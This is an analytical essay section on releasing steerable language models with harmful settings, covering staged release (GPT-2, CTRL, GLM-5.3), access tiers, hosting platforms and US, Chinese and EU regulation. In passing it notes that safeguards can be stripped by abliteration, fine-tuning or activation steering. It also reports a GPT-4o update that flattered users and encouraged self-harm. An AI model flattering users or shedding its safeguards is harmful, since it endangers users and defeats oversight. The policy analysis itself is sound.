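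Labels can make toxic data useful too. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA kept toxic text in the training data and added an instruction to each sample indicating how toxic it was. This lowered the probability of toxic output by up to 61% without reducing accuracy on five language tasks. The models also became slightly better at detecting bias. Korbak and colleagues base their argument for labelling over filtering on similar results.

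For a hosted model, this is a good reason to keep toxic text in the training data, because the company controls the steering and the labels. Publishing the weights gives that control to users. Anyone can then skip the step that reduces toxicity, which in Li and colleagues' case leaves a model more toxic than one trained on clean data. They can also reverse the step, and a representation that is easier to suppress is probably also easier to amplify.

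A developer can reduce this problem by using the labels in training but leaving them out of the published model. For example, it could use a private, labelled model to write polite answers, then fine-tune an unlabelled model on them and publish only that one. Users would get the better default behaviour without a setting that makes the model abusive. Someone who wanted abusive output would have to fine-tune the model or steer its activations, as with any other open-weight model, and a few dozen abusive examples might be enough.

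## How have such models been released, and what do staging and rules achieve?

After deciding what goes into a model's weights, a developer must still decide who may have them, when, and on what terms. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, while Salesforce released CTRL, a model of nearly the same size with control codes, all at once.

### Two decisions in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of writing coherently for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only a version with 124 million parameters at first. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version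 in August and the 1.5 billion version in November.

OpenAI published smaller versions of its model before larger ones, an approach it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses between releases allowed time to analyse the risks and benefits of each size. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with selected researchers. It knew that other laboratories could build and publish something similar, but it expected few to do so at first.

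Salesforce released all its trained CTRL models in September 2019. CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. Keskar and colleagues described CTRL as the largest language model yet released to the public.

CTRL had no control code for harmful text. Its codes named kinds of text, and the closest to a harmful one was probably Conspiracy, which stood for the Reddit forum of that name. But some codes made it easier to use the model in ways that worried OpenAI. OpenAI had pointed out that it could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to generate reviews with a chosen star rating, and it considered this review generator before the May release. A CTRL user could get one-star reviews without fine-tuning by typing `Reviews Rating: 1.0`.

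CTRL was also trained on web pages labelled with their addresses, so a user could invent a CNN address and get a matching article. Keskar and colleagues tried this with a meeting between a US president and a British prime minister. The model wrote about Donald Trump and Theresa May when the date was September 2018, and about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when it was September 2007, although Gordon Brown had replaced Blair that June.

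### Salesforce's case for publishing at once

Keskar and colleagues argued that science depends on openness and replication. They also cited historical evidence that moratoriums researchers impose on themselves are a poor way to govern technologies with many uses. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* adds a comparison with computer security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to defend people against them.

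Salesforce did take some precautions:

- Before the release, it sought advice from outside members of its ethics council and from experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil-society groups.
- The researchers imagined how people might misuse the model. They concentrated on what was possible, because they thought estimates of likelihood had a poor record with new technologies.
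- They asked users not to promote or profit from violence, hate, environmental destruction, human rights abuses or damage to people's health.
- They set up an email address and asked users to report what they were doing with the model.

Keskar and colleagues acknowledged that their code of conduct had no legal force, but hoped it would make people think. The software's instructions also included questions for users, such as how a science-fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story. People with bad intentions were unlikely to write to the monitoring address, but the team also planned to look for uses of the model.

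In the same month, Salesforce made the model easier to run and alter. It offered a version that needed less memory on 19 September and added fine-tuning code on 25 September, according to the project's update log by Keskar and colleagues. It kept the training data private.

The Partnership on AI was also working with OpenAI on when researchers should publish their models, and it had shown Salesforce an early draft of its work on this. The two companies' opposite decisions therefore can't be explained by one of them ignoring outside advice.

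### What OpenAI learned from staging

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had decided not to release the large versions of its own model, GROVER. OpenAI concluded that coordination was possible but difficult, partly because the groups had to talk candidly about unreleased systems and it wasn't clear whom to contact at each organisation.

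Then, a month later, Salesforce released a model larger than the one everybody else was holding back.

As intended, staging gave OpenAI some useful evidence of roughly how much more credible the full GPT-2 model's writing would be before the company released it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI says this made it more inclined to publish the full model.

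Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI had said in August that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but the one it built recognised about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model.

An accuracy of 95% isn't enough. If a model wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum, a detector that correctly classified 95% of both model and human posts would flag 95 of the model's posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 of the model's posts and 10 human ones.

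OpenAI published the full model in November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Larger models were available by then, and OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

These two releases don't show which approach was safer. OpenAI may have found little misuse because staging worked, because the models weren't good enough to be worth misusing, or because nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI expected more misuse once generated text became more reliable. CTRL also makes the effect of staging harder to judge, because from September anyone could get a model of that size. After that, withholding the full GPT-2 could help only to the extent that CTRL was harder to use or wrote worse text.

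A developer acting alone can do only so much by staging a release. OpenAI could delay access to GPT-2, but it couldn't stop others from releasing a similar model. This is a bigger problem today because many more companies publish capable models.

### Staging the controls

The stages of GPT-2's release differed in model size, and each published model came with all its capabilities. The developer of a steerable model could also hold back some of the controls, first hosting the model on its own server and then widening access in steps.

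| Stage | Who can easily raise the harm attributes | What the developer can learn | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, harm attributes fixed at zero | Nobody outside the company | How the model behaves in ordinary use | Yes |
| Hosted model, harm attributes open to vetted users | Approved game studios and testers | How strong the settings are and who needs them | Yes |
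| Hosted model, harm attributes shown to a sample of the public | People in the sample | How many ordinary users turn them up | Yes |
| Published weights, trained without the harm labels | Nobody, though people can fine-tune or steer the model | What outside researchers report | No |
| Published weights, complete | Everyone | What outside researchers report | No |

The hosted stages could show how many people would use a harmful setting if they came across it by chance, which is the most important missing number in the debate about such settings. If a developer showed a toxicity control to 10,000 ordinary users and 300 turned it up, that 3% would be a better estimate than any count of downloads. It would probably be too low, because people behave better when they know a company can see what they type. The developer would also have to find out what those 300 did with the results, since many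 might just be curious.

A hosted test with the harm attributes locked gives very little evidence about a release with them unlocked. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about services that let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers. A developer using such a service to prepare for an open release will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the weights.

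Outside testers who depend on a company for early access may worry about losing it after publishing unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access. For a steerable model, such a board could also require that testers get the harm attributes, which a company might prefer to leave out.

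Staging works only while the weights stay secure. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years, so 12 days left little time for it. A developer that wants outsiders to test a harmful setting would therefore be wise to let them use it on a server rather than send them the weights.

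Publishers of steering tools can also withhold controls, but with the same limits. A company that offers activation steering through its website can hide the features linked to toxicity. If it lets people download the sparse autoencoder, leaving out the names of those features achieves much less, because anyone with the files could find the features again using Eshraghi and colleagues' method.

### The 2026 framework for open weights

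The most detailed current proposal for staging comes from Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and at Zhipu AI. Their framework sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after people have altered the model, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release. It might offer hosted access first, or limit downloads to approved users.
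- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

The developer has to judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, not only by how it behaves as published. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model, so results from the hosted stage wouldn't be enough to justify publishing the weights.

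A built-in harmful setting makes almost no difference to a model's zone under this scheme, because well-resourced attackers don't need it. Such a setting would matter mainly to the group Tse and colleagues call ordinary users, who don't alter weights and rely on tools that others have made.

The framework also covers only models close to the frontier. Its red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. A weak model with a toxicity setting would either fall outside the framework or go straight into its green zone. That seems reasonable for preventing catastrophes, but it gives developers of models like SteerLM little guidance about abuse.

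Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Zhipu then widened access, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations.

Simple methods still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time in Anthropic's tests, and Abliteration launched its version without refusals 17 days after Zhipu's release statement. The early access may well have helped the security partners prepare, but it didn't produce safeguards that held up after the model was published.

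### Between a server and a download

A few technical schemes would let people run a model on their own machines while the developer keeps some control. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and be the only one able to encrypt requests for it, so every request would still have to go through the developer.

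Homomorphic encryption or hardware locking might keep a toxicity setting locked. But Casper and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and SteerLM Llama-2 13B has hundreds of times as many. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment that many developers and users don't have. Casper and colleagues see both as possible steps towards an open release, but they don't count either as one because nobody could run the model independently.

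### After publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to roll the model back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

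The same would be true of a faulty harm attribute. Suppose a developer discovered that a toxicity setting of 3, which it had described as mildly rude, sometimes produced death threats. If the model ran only on the developer's server, it could disable the setting that afternoon, but if it had published the weights, it could only upload a corrected version and hope people switched to it.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, which national AI safety institutes or an international standards body would run. Anyone could download models intended for learning. Models for research and development would require registration and other checks as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful models, and nobody would publish those models' weights.

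A model's tier would be the highest of its ratings on four factors: its abilities, its autonomy, its intended field, and its purpose and safety record. A developer therefore couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. For a weak steerable model, the safety record would matter most. If people have shown that a model's safeguards can be removed, Toh and Jain would give it the narrowest access in its tier, or move it up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Taken literally, this rule would apply to nearly every open-weight model with safety training, so it wouldn't single out those with a harmful setting.

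### What hosting platforms can do

Once a model's weights are public, the websites that distribute them are among the few parties that can still limit access. The best-known example is GPT-4chan. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. He used the model to run bots that posted on the board, and he uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads.

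GPT-4chan was easy to judge because it wrote like 4chan by default. Steerable models are harder to judge. A platform that tested SteerLM with the settings in the sample code would find a polite assistant. To discover that other settings make it toxic, the platform would have to read the documentation and try them, and a model like Mancelle-3B has 844 controls to test.

Casper and colleagues say that sites like Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies, partly because there are so many models. According to Tse and colleagues, the restrictions in an original model's terms of use often disappear when people upload altered copies.

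CTRL's terms have also changed. Salesforce's 2019 announcement suggested uses such as automatically generated stories and news reports. The model's Hugging Face page has a later note that the release is "for research purposes only". The note may deter a company from building a product on CTRL, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

Tse and colleagues want platforms to take over some of the work that developers can no longer do, such as checking who users are and monitoring how they use models. Determined people would go to another site, but even a short application form might deter many of the people who gain most from a built-in setting, because they wouldn't go to much trouble. Platform rules could therefore do more about harmful settings than about fine-tuning, provided the platform knows the settings exist.

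### American and Chinese policy

US federal policy has mostly left these decisions to developers. In 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the risks of powerful open-weight models. Toh and Jain report that it concluded the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but that the government should improve its ability to monitor the models and act if necessary.

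An executive order from President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish their weights.

Even the revoked order would have had no effect on the steerable models released so far. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama 2 13B, the basis of NVIDIA's model, on 2 trillion tokens:

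6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³

The threshold was more than 600 times higher.

Developers in China publish many of the leading open-weight models. The country's national cybersecurity standards committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules. According to Tse and colleagues, it also calls on them to explain the risks to users and list prohibited uses. Salesforce did something similar with its CTRL model in 2019.

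### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, but relaxes some of them for models released under a free and open-source licence. Developers of such models don't have to supply the usual technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

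This relief doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, even if the weights are open. Training Llama 2 13B took about a sixtieth of that number of operations, so a steerable model of its size would avoid the strictest duties unless the European Commission decided that it posed a systemic risk for another reason.

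Tse and colleagues explain that people who alter a model also become responsible for it when their changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a rule of thumb that changes meet this test if they took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Almost nobody who adds a harmful setting to a model or removes its refusals would use a third of the computation that trained the original. Dong and colleagues used about 400,000 conversations to train SteerLM. Even if each were 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them would amount to 0.02% of the text used to train Llama 2. Abliteration needs even less computation. The one-third threshold is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, though it may be a sensible way to decide who has made a substantially new model.

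The Act also bans certain practices outright, and these bans apply to open-source systems too. Since 2 December 2026, they have covered "nudification" systems, which produce fake nude images of real people. An image generator with an "undress" setting would be an obvious target. A toxicity setting for text falls under neither this ban nor the older ones, which cover practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation.

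### Is a labelled setting evidence of purpose?

Several of the Act's rules depend on a system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A labelled harmful setting would normally appear in all three. A base model might be able to write the same abuse, but its documentation wouldn't include instructions for requesting it.

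On this wording, a label should count as evidence of what the provider intended, but not as conclusive evidence, because the same documents can describe a legitimate use. Dong and colleagues, for example, offered their toxicity control for game dialogue and red-teaming, with a default of 0. A regulator could reasonably conclude that NVIDIA intended the model to produce toxic dialogue, but not that it intended people to harass anybody. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that the provider didn't intend but should have expected. A company that published a toxicity scale with a paper discussing malicious users would find it hard to deny that it could have foreseen such misuse.

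The evidence may have few consequences, however. Article 3 defines intended purpose for AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system, so someone who publishes bare weights may not have supplied a system. The company that builds a chatbot on those weights has supplied one, and its instructions and advertising would then matter more than the model developer's. Intended purpose also matters mainly for deciding whether a system is high-risk, and the list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and grading exams but not writing insults.

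A label would matter much more under a ban based on a system's intended use. If the ban covered systems intended for harassment, a developer whose model had a setting called "harass" would struggle to defend it, while one that had trained on the same messages without labels could say that it had made a general-purpose model. The first developer could also rename the setting "villain" and describe it as a tool for novelists. To prevent such evasion, a regulator would have to test what the setting does as well as read what the developer calls it.
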